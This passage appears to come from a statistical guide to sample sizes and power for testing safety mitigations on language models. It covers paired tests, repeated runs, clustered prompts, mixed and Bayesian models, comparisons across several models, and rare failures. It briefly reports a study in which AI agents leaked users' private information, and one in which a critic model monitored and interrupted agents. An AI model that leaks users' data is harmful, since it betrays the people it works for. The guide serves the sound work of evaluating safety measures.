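Failures on real models are often more concentrated than this. Suppose 2% of prompts fail about half the time and the rest never fail. The baseline is still 1%, but the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.5, close to the values that the AIRBench results implied for two small open models. If the mitigation again halves every rate, a paired test needs about 3,120 prompts with one run per prompt, or 660 with ten. An unpaired test with ten runs per prompt needs about 2,215 prompts per arm. Pairing therefore helps most when repeated runs of the same prompt give the most similar results.

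### McNemar's test

With one run per version, each prompt has one of four outcomes. It can pass in both versions, fail in both, fail only without the mitigation, or fail only with it. Prompts with the same outcome twice say nothing about which version is better. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, the prompts whose outcome changed. Let b be the number that failed only without the mitigation and c the number that failed only with it. If the mitigation does nothing, each discordant pair is equally likely to fall on either side. The psychologist Quinn McNemar's test, published in 1947, compares

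(b − c)² / (b + c)

with 3.84, the square of 1.96.

In the running example, an average of 42.6 of the 4,440 prompts would fail only without the mitigation, 20.4 only with it, and 1.8 in both versions. Those counts give a statistic of about 7.8, the square of the familiar 2.80. Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed only slightly here because so few prompts fail in both versions. Even a high-risk prompt fails less than one time in ten, so one run of each version rarely produces two failures, and the correlation between the paired outcomes is only 0.05.

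At the other extreme, a system might always respond the same way to a given prompt. If 1% of prompts always fail and the mitigation fixes half of them without breaking any others, every discordant pair favours the mitigation, and the formula gives a sample size of about 1,560 prompts. This is the minimum for any paired test of this halving with one run per prompt. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the general upper limit on the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes with known rates. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the limit is 0.71, which is the correlation in this best case.

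Results on capability tests are often correlated enough that a paired test needs far fewer questions. Kotawala compared every pair of five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four public tests, making 40 comparisons. A test on independent samples needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the independent-samples formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) These comparisons were between different models, on questions that they often got wrong, so the ratios don't apply to a failure that occurs in 1% of runs.

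### When more runs stop helping

Repeated runs shrink only the within-prompt part of the variance, not the part that comes from the choice of prompts. In the two-group example, the two parts are equal at about 77 runs per prompt with pairing and about 15 without. Even with unlimited runs, the paired test would need about 57 prompts, compared with 287 per arm for the unpaired test. In the more concentrated population, where ρ is 0.5, the two parts are equal at only seven runs per prompt with pairing.

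Repeated runs reach their limit even sooner on programming problems, where Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744 among the 14 models they pooled. For a single model's score, repetition can divide the variance by at most 1/ρ, which is 1.34 at that median. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which makes responses less random than the settings many evaluators choose, and ρ would probably be lower at a higher temperature.

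Their experiment also included a before-and-after comparison of a detailed and a minimal instruction on the same problems. This comparison could not reliably detect a change smaller than about five percentage points, which is ten times the reduction in the running example.

The best number of runs depends on what a new prompt costs. Someone has to write it, check that it tests the intended failure, and make sure the scoring rule works on it. Zhou and colleagues derive the cheapest number of runs for measuring one model. For a paired comparison of two versions, the same argument gives

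m = √[(within-prompt part / between-prompt part) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a run) / 2]

In the two-group example, this is about six runs if a prompt costs as much as a run, and about 20 if it costs ten times as much. With ρ at 0.5, these numbers fall to two and six. Zhou and colleagues could estimate ρ to within about 0.1 on average from a pilot with two or three runs per prompt, but the failure rate on their problems was far above 1%.

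If the claim is only about the test prompts, the between-prompt part does not apply. The evaluator in the example then needs about 4,380 runs per arm, however they are divided among the prompts, as long as the set has the assumed mixture of risks.

Miller advises against trying to remove the noise by lowering the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word or word fragment. In his example of a true-or-false test, this makes the model always right or always wrong on each question, whatever its difficulty, and triples the smallest variance that repeated runs could reach. The damage can be worse for rare failures. A prompt that fails in 9.1% of runs may well have a safe response as its most likely one, so a test at temperature zero could find no failures in a system that fails 1% of the time in use. Where the outcome depends on a single word, Miller suggests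 reading that word's probability directly from the model, which removes the within-prompt noise without changing the system, but few safety failures consist of a single word.

### Few discordant pairs

McNemar's statistic also relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when b and c are small. The exact version of the test treats each discordant pair as a fair coin toss. Five changes in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so the exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

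An experiment in *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) ran into this limit. It used 60 school mathematics problems to test several methods that check a model's answer and may replace it. The unaided model got four problems wrong, so a method that replaced only wrong answers could change at most four results, and correcting all four would have given a p-value of 0.125. Sethi calculates that 60 problems gave 7.9% power to detect a five-point improvement, and that 80% power would have required 157. The figure of 157 assumes the method never spoils a correct answer. If it repaired 7% of answers and spoiled 2%, detecting the same five-point improvement with 80% power would require about 275 problems by the normal formula.

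In safety tests with one run per prompt, the number of improvements also cannot exceed the number of failures without the mitigation. With a baseline failure rate of 1%, the exact test would need about 790 prompts for 80% power to detect a mitigation that eliminated the failure. It would need about 1,580 to detect one that halved the rate and never caused a new failure.

Even with more failures, the exact test has somewhat less power than the formula implies. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 prompts and a planned power of 80%, its median power was 76%, and in the worst setting it missed the target by about ten points. The ordinary McNemar test had a median power of 79%. In the running example, the exact test needs roughly 400 prompts on top of the 4,440. The formula worked well on real data with larger gaps between models, of 6 to 10 points. Kotawala drew the prescribed number of questions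 1,000 times for each of three comparisons, and power was between 79.6% and 82.7%.

The problem is less obvious when each prompt is run repeatedly. Only about six of the 57 prompts that would suffice with unlimited runs are high-risk, so the result would depend on those six however many runs the evaluator made. A study with so few influential prompts needs a simulation to check its power and false-positive rate.

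Two of Sethi's other findings apply to any before-and-after test. First, the three methods that relied on a verifier replaced none of the answers on the 60 mathematics problems, so the comparison could not show whether replacement works. An evaluator testing a filter should therefore record how often it acts. Second, only one problem had a better outcome under any method, and the same request for that problem, repeated at temperature zero, had returned different answers, so the gain was noise from calling the model again. Running the unmitigated system twice on the same prompts shows how many outcomes change without any mitigation.

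The bootstrap, a common method for computing uncertainty, fails when no outcomes change. It resamples the observed data many times and measures how much the estimate varies. If every before-and-after pair agrees, every resample gives the same estimate, and the confidence interval has zero width. In an earlier experiment, Sethi found no changes on 30 tasks, of which only 26 turned out to be distinct. The 95% upper bound on the share of tasks that could change was still 10.9%.

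### How large existing tests are

Kaur calculated power for eight safety suites by treating the two versions as independent samples. Power was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts), two widely used collections of harmful requests. Evaluators normally send the same suite to both versions, so pairing the results by prompt could improve these figures.

With one run per prompt, pairing raises the power of a two-sided test on the largest suite (2,100 prompts) from 47% to 49% in the two-group example. In the best case, where the same prompts always fail and the mitigation fixes failures without causing new ones, pairing raises power to about 95%. For AdvBench, that best case would give only about 5% power, because it would produce 2.6 discordant pairs on average and the exact test needs at least six to reach significance.

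Repeating runs is the better way to raise power for a suite of that size. With ten runs of each AdvBench prompt in each version, the formula gives 82% power in the two-group example and about 70% if ρ is 0.5. This requires 10,400 runs but no new prompts. Both power estimates assume that AdvBench is a fair sample of the prompts that matter. Kaur also tested a higher baseline of 8%, at which half the suites had adequate power to detect a halving of the failure rate with one run per prompt.

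Kotawala's audit of capability tests uses a paired design. Its main measure is the resolution ratio, the number of questions in the test divided by the number needed for 80% power to detect a difference as large as the one observed. The ratio was below 1, meaning that the test was too small by that standard, in 11 of the 40 comparisons between open models. It was also below 1 in four of the nine comparisons between adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

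One of the 11 had a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, close to the half-point reduction in the running example. The ordinary McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. The 10,042 questions were only about half as many as needed. The running example needs fewer than 5,000 because outcomes vary much less near a 1% failure rate than near 50%.

Evaluators need more prompts when they test many differences at once. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5% across 40 comparisons, Kotawala's tests needed 2.11 times as many questions. With the same correction, an evaluator who tests a mitigation separately in 16 policy areas needs about 1.84 times as many prompts in each area. Evaluators also need more questions if they check results as they arrive and stop when the results look significant. On MMLU-Pro, a test that remained valid at every possible stopping point needed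 2.15 times as many questions as one with a fixed size.

### Related prompts and uneven effects

Pairing does not remove the correlation between related prompts. The relevant correlation is now between the differences dᵢ within a group, which will resemble one another if the mitigation works on some topics but not on others. Miller's standard errors for clustered questions have a paired version that uses these differences.

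Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject and measured the intraclass correlation of the score differences between models. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was only 0.036, but the subjects averaged 859 questions each, so the design effect was 31.5 and the number of questions required rose from 432 to 13,621. The gap between these two models came mainly from a few subjects. Of the nine comparisons between models adjacent in the ranking, the number with too few questions rose from four to six.

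That count depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. It was five when Kotawala split each subject in half and nine when the groups were four levels of difficulty. Many sets of attack prompts have no natural grouping, and the prompts may share a template or trick that nobody has labelled. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from numerical representations of the prompts' meaning and combine them with a Bayesian model. On tests of resistance to attacks, this reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

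A safety filter for one topic, for example, has an uneven effect. Suppose the 500 prompts in the running example come from 20 topics and the filter works in only two. The evidence that it works then comes from two topics, however many prompts and runs they contain. Adding prompts from those topics would strengthen only claims about them, so an evaluator interested in the filter's general value would do better to add topics.

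### Counting prompts or responses

A test with several runs per prompt can report the share of responses that failed or the share of prompts with at least one failure. The Claude 2 model card gave only a count of prompts, four of 328, with five responses each. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that failed. If the card counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between four and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. Kaur notes that the model failed in about half the responses to one of the four prompts, so the failures were not isolated accidents.

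The choice also affects how effective a mitigation appears. A prompt that fails in half of its runs has a 97% chance of failing at least once in five runs. If the mitigation halves the failure rate to 25%, that chance falls only to 76%. A count of prompts that fail at least once would therefore show a small improvement, even though users would see half as many harmful responses.

In the running example with ten runs per prompt, the share of prompts with any failure falls from 7.0% to 4.2%, a 41% reduction instead of 50%. Reducing ten results to a single yes or no also discards information. McNemar's test on those yes-or-no outcomes needs about 620 prompts, compared with 500 for a paired test on the failure rates. Counting prompts with any failure makes sense when an attacker needs only one success, but the evaluator should then fix the number of runs per prompt, because that share rises with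 every additional run.

### Prompts chosen because they failed

Developers often keep a list of prompts that caused failures and rerun it after each change, which makes almost any mitigation look good. Suppose an evaluator runs 5,000 prompts once without the mitigation and 50 fail. If those 50 are rerun with a mitigation that does nothing, only about four will fail again, an apparent reduction of 92%. The first run selected prompts that were risky but had also failed partly by chance, so most of them pass when rerun.

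The remedy is to run the unmitigated system again on the selected prompts and discard the results used to select them. The prompts then make an efficient test. Their true baseline failure rate is about 8.3%, and a test of about 53 such prompts, each run ten times on each version of the system, has 80% power to detect a halving of that rate, though only for prompts of that kind. The test should exclude prompts that the developers used while designing the mitigation, since the mitigation may work only on their exact wording.

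### Power calculated after the study

Some studies report retrospective power, meaning their power to detect the effect they found. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether AI agents that operate a user's email, calendar and other applications would disclose private information to the wrong person. The 117 scenarios contained some items that the agent had to share and others that it had to withhold. An appendix reports a retrospective power of 1.000 for a defence that reduced leakage from 65% to 40%.

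The appendix measures the size of this effect with Cohen's h, which puts differences between proportions on a common scale:

h = 2 arcsin √0.65 − 2 arcsin √0.40 = 0.506

For two independent groups of n scenarios each, the power depends on h × √(n/2). With 117 scenarios per group, it is about 97%. The published power of 1.000 matches h × √117, which leaves out the uncertainty of the second group. That formula would be right for a paired test if the outcomes with and without the defence had a correlation of 0.5. The scenarios were paired, but calculating the power of a paired test requires the correlation, which can't be worked out from the two percentages.

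The scenarios are also variants of only 28 original situations. If all the variants of one situation had the same outcome, each group would contain 28 independent observations, and the power of an unpaired test would be about 47%. The actual power is probably well above that, but the figure of 1.000 does not account for possible correlation between variants.

The same appendix reports power of 99.7% and 99.9% for two comparisons between agents that received the application data as text and agents that worked through the screens. These values match a sample of 50 scenarios. But the leakage rates for the agents using screens, 43% and 80%, come from only the 14 and 10 runs that got far enough to be counted. With those sample sizes, the power for independent groups is roughly 65% and 60%.

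None of this puts the defences in doubt. A drop from 65% to 40% is large enough to detect with only about 59 independent scenarios per arm under the formula. The main results show an even larger reduction, from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0% across three models and three defences. Those rates exclude refusals, and the defences changed how often the agents completed the task, so the rates with and without defences may cover different scenarios. Over all scenarios, leakage still fell from 37.7% to between 12.5% and 15.4%.

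More fundamentally, retrospective power adds no information to the p-value. A result with a p-value of 0.05 lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the power to detect an effect of that size is 50%. Retrospective power rises as the p-value falls, so a significant result will always seem to come from a study with at least 50% power, even if the true effect is much smaller than the estimate and the study was lucky to detect it. A non-significant result will always seem to come from a study with less than 50% power.

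Kotawala's resolution ratio has the same limitation when it is calculated from the observed difference, as the paper acknowledges. The ratio then equals the squared test statistic divided by 7.85. It becomes useful for planning when the evaluator chooses the smallest reduction worth detecting before seeing any results.

After the study, a confidence interval is more informative than a power calculation. For a drop from 65% to 40% with 117 independent scenarios per arm, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 13 to 37 percentage points. A developer can compare the lower end with the smallest reduction that would justify using the defence.

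## Tests across several models

The tests described so far compare two versions of one system, so they show only what the mitigation does to that system, however many prompts and runs they use. Responses from one model version share the same parameters and training, so treating them as separate participants inflates the sample size, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists who experiment on language models.

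The distinction matters because mitigations often work better on some models than on others, as the uneven effect of the claude.ai system prompt on two Anthropic models suggests.

### How many models a study needs

Let δ be the average reduction over all the models that a claim covers, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true reductions between those models. An evaluator tests M of them, with n runs of each model in each arm and a fresh prompt for every run. The average observed reduction then has variance

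τ²/M + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M × n)

More runs per model shrink only the second term. Only more models shrink the first.

Suppose the average reduction is 0.5 points, as in the running example, and τ is also 0.5 points. If the reductions follow a normal curve, the mitigation raises the failure rate on about 16% of models. With unlimited runs the second term vanishes, and the usual formula gives 7.85 × τ²/δ², or about eight models. But the evaluator has to estimate τ from the same few models, and a t-test on the per-model reductions, which accounts for that uncertainty, requires ten. With five models the power is about 40%, and with three about 18%, however many prompts each model answers.

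| Runs of each model per arm | Models needed for 80% power | Total runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 5,700 |
| 595 | 18 | 10,710 |
| 4,670 | 11 | 51,370 |
| Unlimited | 10 | Unlimited |

The design that needs the fewest total runs tests many models with relatively few runs each. Psychologists face the same choice between more people and more trials per person, and *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that more people give the greatest power. But with 100 runs per model, each model fails only about once without the mitigation, so the study provides almost no information about any single model. Setting up 57 models may also cost more than the runs it saves.

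The number of models needed depends heavily on τ. With unlimited runs, five models are enough if τ is 0.25 points, but 34 are needed if it is 1 point. A small pilot can't show which value is right, because with six models the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, even if every model's own reduction is known exactly.

As with groups of prompts, the spread across models depends on whether effects are measured as absolute or relative reductions. If models' baseline failure rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and the mitigation halves each rate, the relative reduction is 50% for every model, but the absolute reductions have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. An evaluator who expects a constant relative effect should therefore plan and analyse the study in relative terms, provided each model produces enough failures to estimate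 a ratio.

### Fixed and random effects

Statisticians call a factor fixed when a claim covers only the levels in the study, and random when those levels are a sample from a wider population. A study of ten models with 467 runs each per arm (4,670 runs per arm in all) has about 80% power to detect the average reduction across those models if they are treated as fixed. Power falls to about 47% if the models are treated as random and τ is 0.5 points.

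Using the fixed analysis to support the wider claim produces too many false positives. If the mitigation has no effect on average but τ is 0.5 points, the fixed analysis of this study gives a significant average effect about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Extra runs raise this rate, to about 46% with 4,670 runs of each model per arm, because they shrink the standard error around an average that applies only to these ten models.

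The psychologist Clark described this mistake in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers were testing a sample of people on a sample of words, then analysing the results as if only the people had been sampled. This analysis supported conclusions about other people but not about other words, though the researchers usually claimed both. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that ignoring one of the two samples could, in extreme cases, raise the false-positive rate to at least ten times its intended level. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the argument to language models in a re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning.

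In most safety tests every model answers the same prompts, so models and prompts are crossed. A prompt that is unusually easy to fix may then affect the results for all the models at once. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the variance for this design. Written for reductions, with N prompts and every model running each prompt once with and once without the mitigation, it is

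τ²/M + ω²/N + (remaining variance) / (M × N)

Here ω is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the reduction averaged over models. The remaining variance includes the randomness of single runs and any tendency of the mitigation to work on particular combinations of model and prompt.

Each sample therefore sets its own upper limit on power. Judd and colleagues give an example in which each item appears in only one condition. With eight items that account for 30% of the variance, their formula gives at most about 20% power to detect a medium-sized effect, even with unlimited participants.

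This also happens in the two-group example if the same tenth of prompts is high-risk for every model. With 20 prompts, power stays below about 40% however many models the evaluator adds. With 500 prompts and ten models, the prompts add only about 15% to the variance from the models, so the money is better spent on more models.

Judd and colleagues also note that a more homogeneous sample raises power but supports a narrower claim. Testing ten models from one developer will probably give a smaller τ than testing models from ten developers, but the result then applies only to the one developer's models.

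### Generalised linear mixed models

The variance formulas suit a balanced study in which every model answers every prompt equally often. Real data have gaps, and failures are yes-or-no outcomes that are often rare. A generalised linear mixed model handles both. For model j on prompt i, with x equal to 1 when the mitigation is on and 0 when it is off, a suitable version is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + uⱼ + vᵢ + (β₁ + aⱼ + bᵢ) × x

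The left side is the log-odds of failure, which can take any value, so adding terms on the right never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. β₀ is the baseline for a typical model and prompt, and uⱼ and vᵢ raise or lower it for model j and prompt i. β₁ is the typical effect of the mitigation, about −0.70 if the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. aⱼ and bᵢ let that effect differ between models and between prompts.

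The statistical model assumes that each set of adjustments is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The software estimates the standard deviations of these distributions along with β₀ and β₁. The standard deviation of aⱼ on the log-odds scale is τ.

Many published analyses leave out aⱼ, the term that matters most for a claim about other models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models for a memory error whose odds differed about sixfold between two settings of conversation memory. A supplementary analysis treated the models as a sample from a wider population, and differences between them accounted for 36% of the variance on the log-odds scale. Six models give a very imprecise estimate of that variance, as the paper acknowledges. More seriously, the analysis lets the models' baselines differ but not the effect of memory. Its standard error for that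 effect therefore leaves out τ, and a narrow interval doesn't show that the effect would hold in a seventh model.

*DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, lets the effect of fertility, the number of pieces a model's tokenizer splits a word into, vary by model. Different models' tokenizers penalise different languages, so the effects had opposite signs and a single pooled estimate was close to zero. A pooled analysis would likewise hide the effects of a mitigation that helps half the models and harms the other half.

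#### Partial pooling

A mixed model doesn't take each model's observed effect at face value. It moves the estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the model has few runs. In the simplest case, with normal data, the estimate for one model is

w × (that model's observed reduction) + (1 − w) × (average reduction)

w = τ² / (τ² + variance of that model's observed reduction)

This method is called partial pooling. In the running example, where τ is 0.5 points, w is 0.14 for a model with 100 runs per arm, 0.50 with 595 and 0.89 with 4,670. A model with 595 runs per arm and an observed reduction of 1.5 points would have an estimated reduction of 1 point.

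Partial pooling reduces error on average, because extreme results from small samples are usually partly luck. It also gives a usable estimate for a model with no failures, whose observed log-odds would be minus infinity. The danger for safety work is that when a mitigation really harms one model, partial pooling can make the harm look like bad luck. If failures rose by 0.5 percentage points on a model with 595 runs per arm while the average reduction was 0.5 points, the pooled estimate for that model would be no change. An evaluator should report the unpooled result alongside the pooled estimate and run that model again.

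#### What the models gain and assume

In the work that introduced its two accuracy targets, NIST fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three public tests: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For accuracy on a wider population of questions, the mixed models gave similar central estimates to direct averages but narrower intervals. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading tables and one on spotting logical fallacies, both had average scores of about 83%, but the language models answered each table question more consistently, so a test of fallacies would gain more from repeated runs.

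Keller and colleagues obtained correct estimates both in simulation and on real data, but NIST cautions that the statistical model must be well specified. For failure rates, this means that the adjustments follow roughly normal distributions on the log-odds scale. They would be far from normal if 2% of prompts failed half the time and the rest never failed. NIST's intervals also describe only the 22 tested models' accuracy on more questions of the same kind, not the accuracy of an untested model.

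β₁ needs the same care as the within-group odds ratios discussed earlier, because it describes a typical model and prompt. To report a reduction in points, the evaluator should average the predicted failure rates with and without the mitigation.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian version of the same model adds a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including the standard deviations. It produces a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is given the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends this approach for agent tests that are too expensive to repeat often, including those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

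Their first example has one AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers. In the hierarchical model, the number of correct answers in each domain follows a binomial distribution, and the log-odds of a correct answer differ by domain and come from a shared normal distribution. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all answers would be about 78%, because most of them were reasoning answers. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. Both numbers are legitimate, but they measure different things, and a developer whose users mostly ask reasoning questions might prefer the plain average.

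Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for comparing two models by their 95% posterior intervals. The models differ if the intervals don't overlap, and perform equivalently if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The equivalence criterion is unsafe for mitigation tests because a system with very few runs has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. An evaluator who applied it would mistake a lack of data for evidence of no effect. The posterior distribution of the reduction is a better guide, because the evaluator can compare it directly with the smallest reduction that matters.

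Priors matter most when there are few models. In the coding and reasoning example, one prior for the spread between domains is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 log-odds. If the same prior were used for the spread of a mitigation's effect between models, it would give a 95% probability to values below 0.2. For comparison, halving the odds is a change of 0.69. With only three models, the result would largely reflect the prior's assumption that the mitigation works about equally well on all of them. Longjohn and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing priors and the heavier computation among this approach's drawbacks. An evaluator can at least refit the statistical model with a wider prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

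The main alternative is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, such as models or tasks, instead of single answers. It needs no prior, but it works poorly with few clusters. With three models, it understates the variance of their average by a third.

A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared the two approaches with simpler intervals. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates, which could produce spurious differences between models. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, while the hierarchical models' estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to it. This stability is useful in small agent tests, but it doesn't prove the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior can keep even wrong estimates stable.

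### Models, scaffolds and the limits of more tasks

An agent is a model working through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scaffold matters, using 29,923 runs of 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine tests. They counted one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They fitted a Bayesian mixed model with adjustments for tasks, models, scaffolds and each pair of these.

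They define reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences. To rank models on one test with I tasks and A scaffolds, it is

reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/I + σ²(model × scaffold)/A + σ²(rest)/(I × A)]

As the number of tasks I grows, every term that contains I vanishes but the model-by-scaffold term remains, so adding tasks can't remove the advantage a model gets from a scaffold that happens to suit it.

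This limit was severe in practice. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine tests instead of concentrating them in one helped more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

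The estimates for single tests are rough because each test used only two or three scaffolds. For instance, the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web had a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The study also measured task success rather than the effect of a mitigation, but the same algebra applies. If a mitigation's effect depends on the scaffold, the variance of its average effect includes a term that shrinks only as the number of scaffolds grows. A filter tested on twelve models in one scaffold has a sample of one scaffold, which is not a problem for a company that will deploy the filter only in that scaffold.

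### An intervention tested on three models

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a mitigation whose effect differed greatly between models. A small critic model monitored an agent and predicted whether it would fail. If failure seemed likely, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On held-out data, the critic scored 0.94 at distinguishing runs that would fail from those that would succeed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

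The researchers tried both interventions, with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks failed for the version that added a warning without the adjustment. Positive numbers mean more failures.

| Test | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | +5.7 | +3.0 | +29.3 |
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | +10.0 | +11.1 | +34.5 |
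| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | −2.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

On ALFWorld, the same warning helped Qwen and appeared to harm MiniMax. Only Qwen's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.014), and Vasudev and colleagues describe even that as close to their detection limit. There is much stronger evidence that the size of the effect varies between models. MiniMax's performance fell far more than that of the other two models on both question-answering tests, and even the best of the four versions raised MiniMax's failure rate on HotPotQA by 25.5 points.

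On HotPotQA, failures increased by an average of 12.7 points across the three models. A t-test on the three changes gives a p-value of about 0.27 and a 95% interval from a 23-point decrease to a 49-point increase. The harm to MiniMax is clear, but three models are too few to establish the average effect on other models of this kind.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the differences with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful tasks that it spoils. With baseline failure rate p, the failure rate falls by

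p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if the failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the recovery rate and d is the disruption rate. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen had an r of about 12% and a d of about 56%, which put the threshold at about 82%. Qwen failed 89% of tasks, so the formula correctly predicted an improvement. MiniMax had more than seven disruptions for each recovery.

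For rare failures the condition is much stricter. At a baseline of 1%, a mitigation that rescues half of the failing runs has no net benefit if it also causes failures in 0.5% of the runs that would have gone well. The mitigation could reduce failures in one model and increase them in another with the same recovery rate, because of a difference in disruption too small for a 50-task pilot to detect.

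### Related models and narrower claims

Any calculation that treats models as a random sample is open to the objection that evaluators choose models that are popular, affordable and available. Many of these models come from a few developers, and successive versions often share data and training methods. Luettgau and colleagues themselves expect models with similar parameters to perform alike.

Treating the model family as the cluster in the statistical analysis addresses part of this problem. Suppose ten models come from two families of five, and the mitigation's effects within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the ten models provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. For 80% power with τ at 0.5 points, the evaluator would need about seven such families, or 35 models. There may not be seven independent families to test, and models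 from different families can also resemble one another.

Hardy and colleagues limit their inference to frontier models like those in their data. No formula can extend their results to future models, which may respond differently to a filter or a system prompt.

The evaluator can avoid the objection by limiting the claim to the named models. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software around AI agents, does roughly this. It computes its main interval by resampling tasks while keeping the same models. It also reports separate results for five models and recalculates the pooled result leaving out one model at a time, which shows whether one model is responsible for the finding.

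In the running example, testing the average over ten named models takes about 467 runs of each model per arm. Showing a halving on each of the ten separately takes about 7,900, with the strict correction for multiple tests used earlier. The agent study uses Holm's method, a less strict correction that relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

A developer often needs only a narrow claim, because the decision concerns a particular model. Suppose ten earlier models, all measured without error, show an average reduction of 0.5 points with τ at 0.5 points. The 95% prediction interval for the next model runs from a reduction of 1.7 points to an increase of 0.7 points. Testing that model directly with 4,670 runs per arm would measure its reduction to within about 0.35 points.

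## Rare failures

Testing the mitigated model directly is practical when the baseline failure rate is 1%, but many of the failures that worry developers most are much rarer. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 0.0559% for how often GPT-5.2 Thinking violated policy in internal safety tests. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 84,000 runs per arm.

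At low rates p(1 − p) is nearly p, so for a halving the sample-size formula simplifies to

n ≈ 7.85 × (p + p/2) / (p/2)² ≈ 47 / p

The required runs therefore grow as one over the baseline rate, the pattern seen earlier for a fixed relative reduction.

### What a clean result shows

Tests for rare failures often find none. If the true failure rate is p, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

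(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983. Kaur calculates that observing no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts.

That bound may be far above the rate that matters. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance of completing 520 prompts, run once each, without a failure. If the 520 runs are instead ten runs each of 52 prompts, and ρ is 0.5, that chance rises to 86% under the beta-binomial model.

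A likelihood ratio shows how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. It is the probability of the result at the higher of two rates divided by its probability at the lower one:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur finds a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An evaluator who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and that probability drops to 7%.

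| Baseline failure rate | Chance that 520 runs are clean | Clean runs needed to bound the rate at the baseline | Runs per arm to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 47,050 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 471,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 4.7 million |

Whether one observed failure counts for or against the system depends on the rates being compared. A single failure in 520 runs favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05%, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54. The same result favours 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

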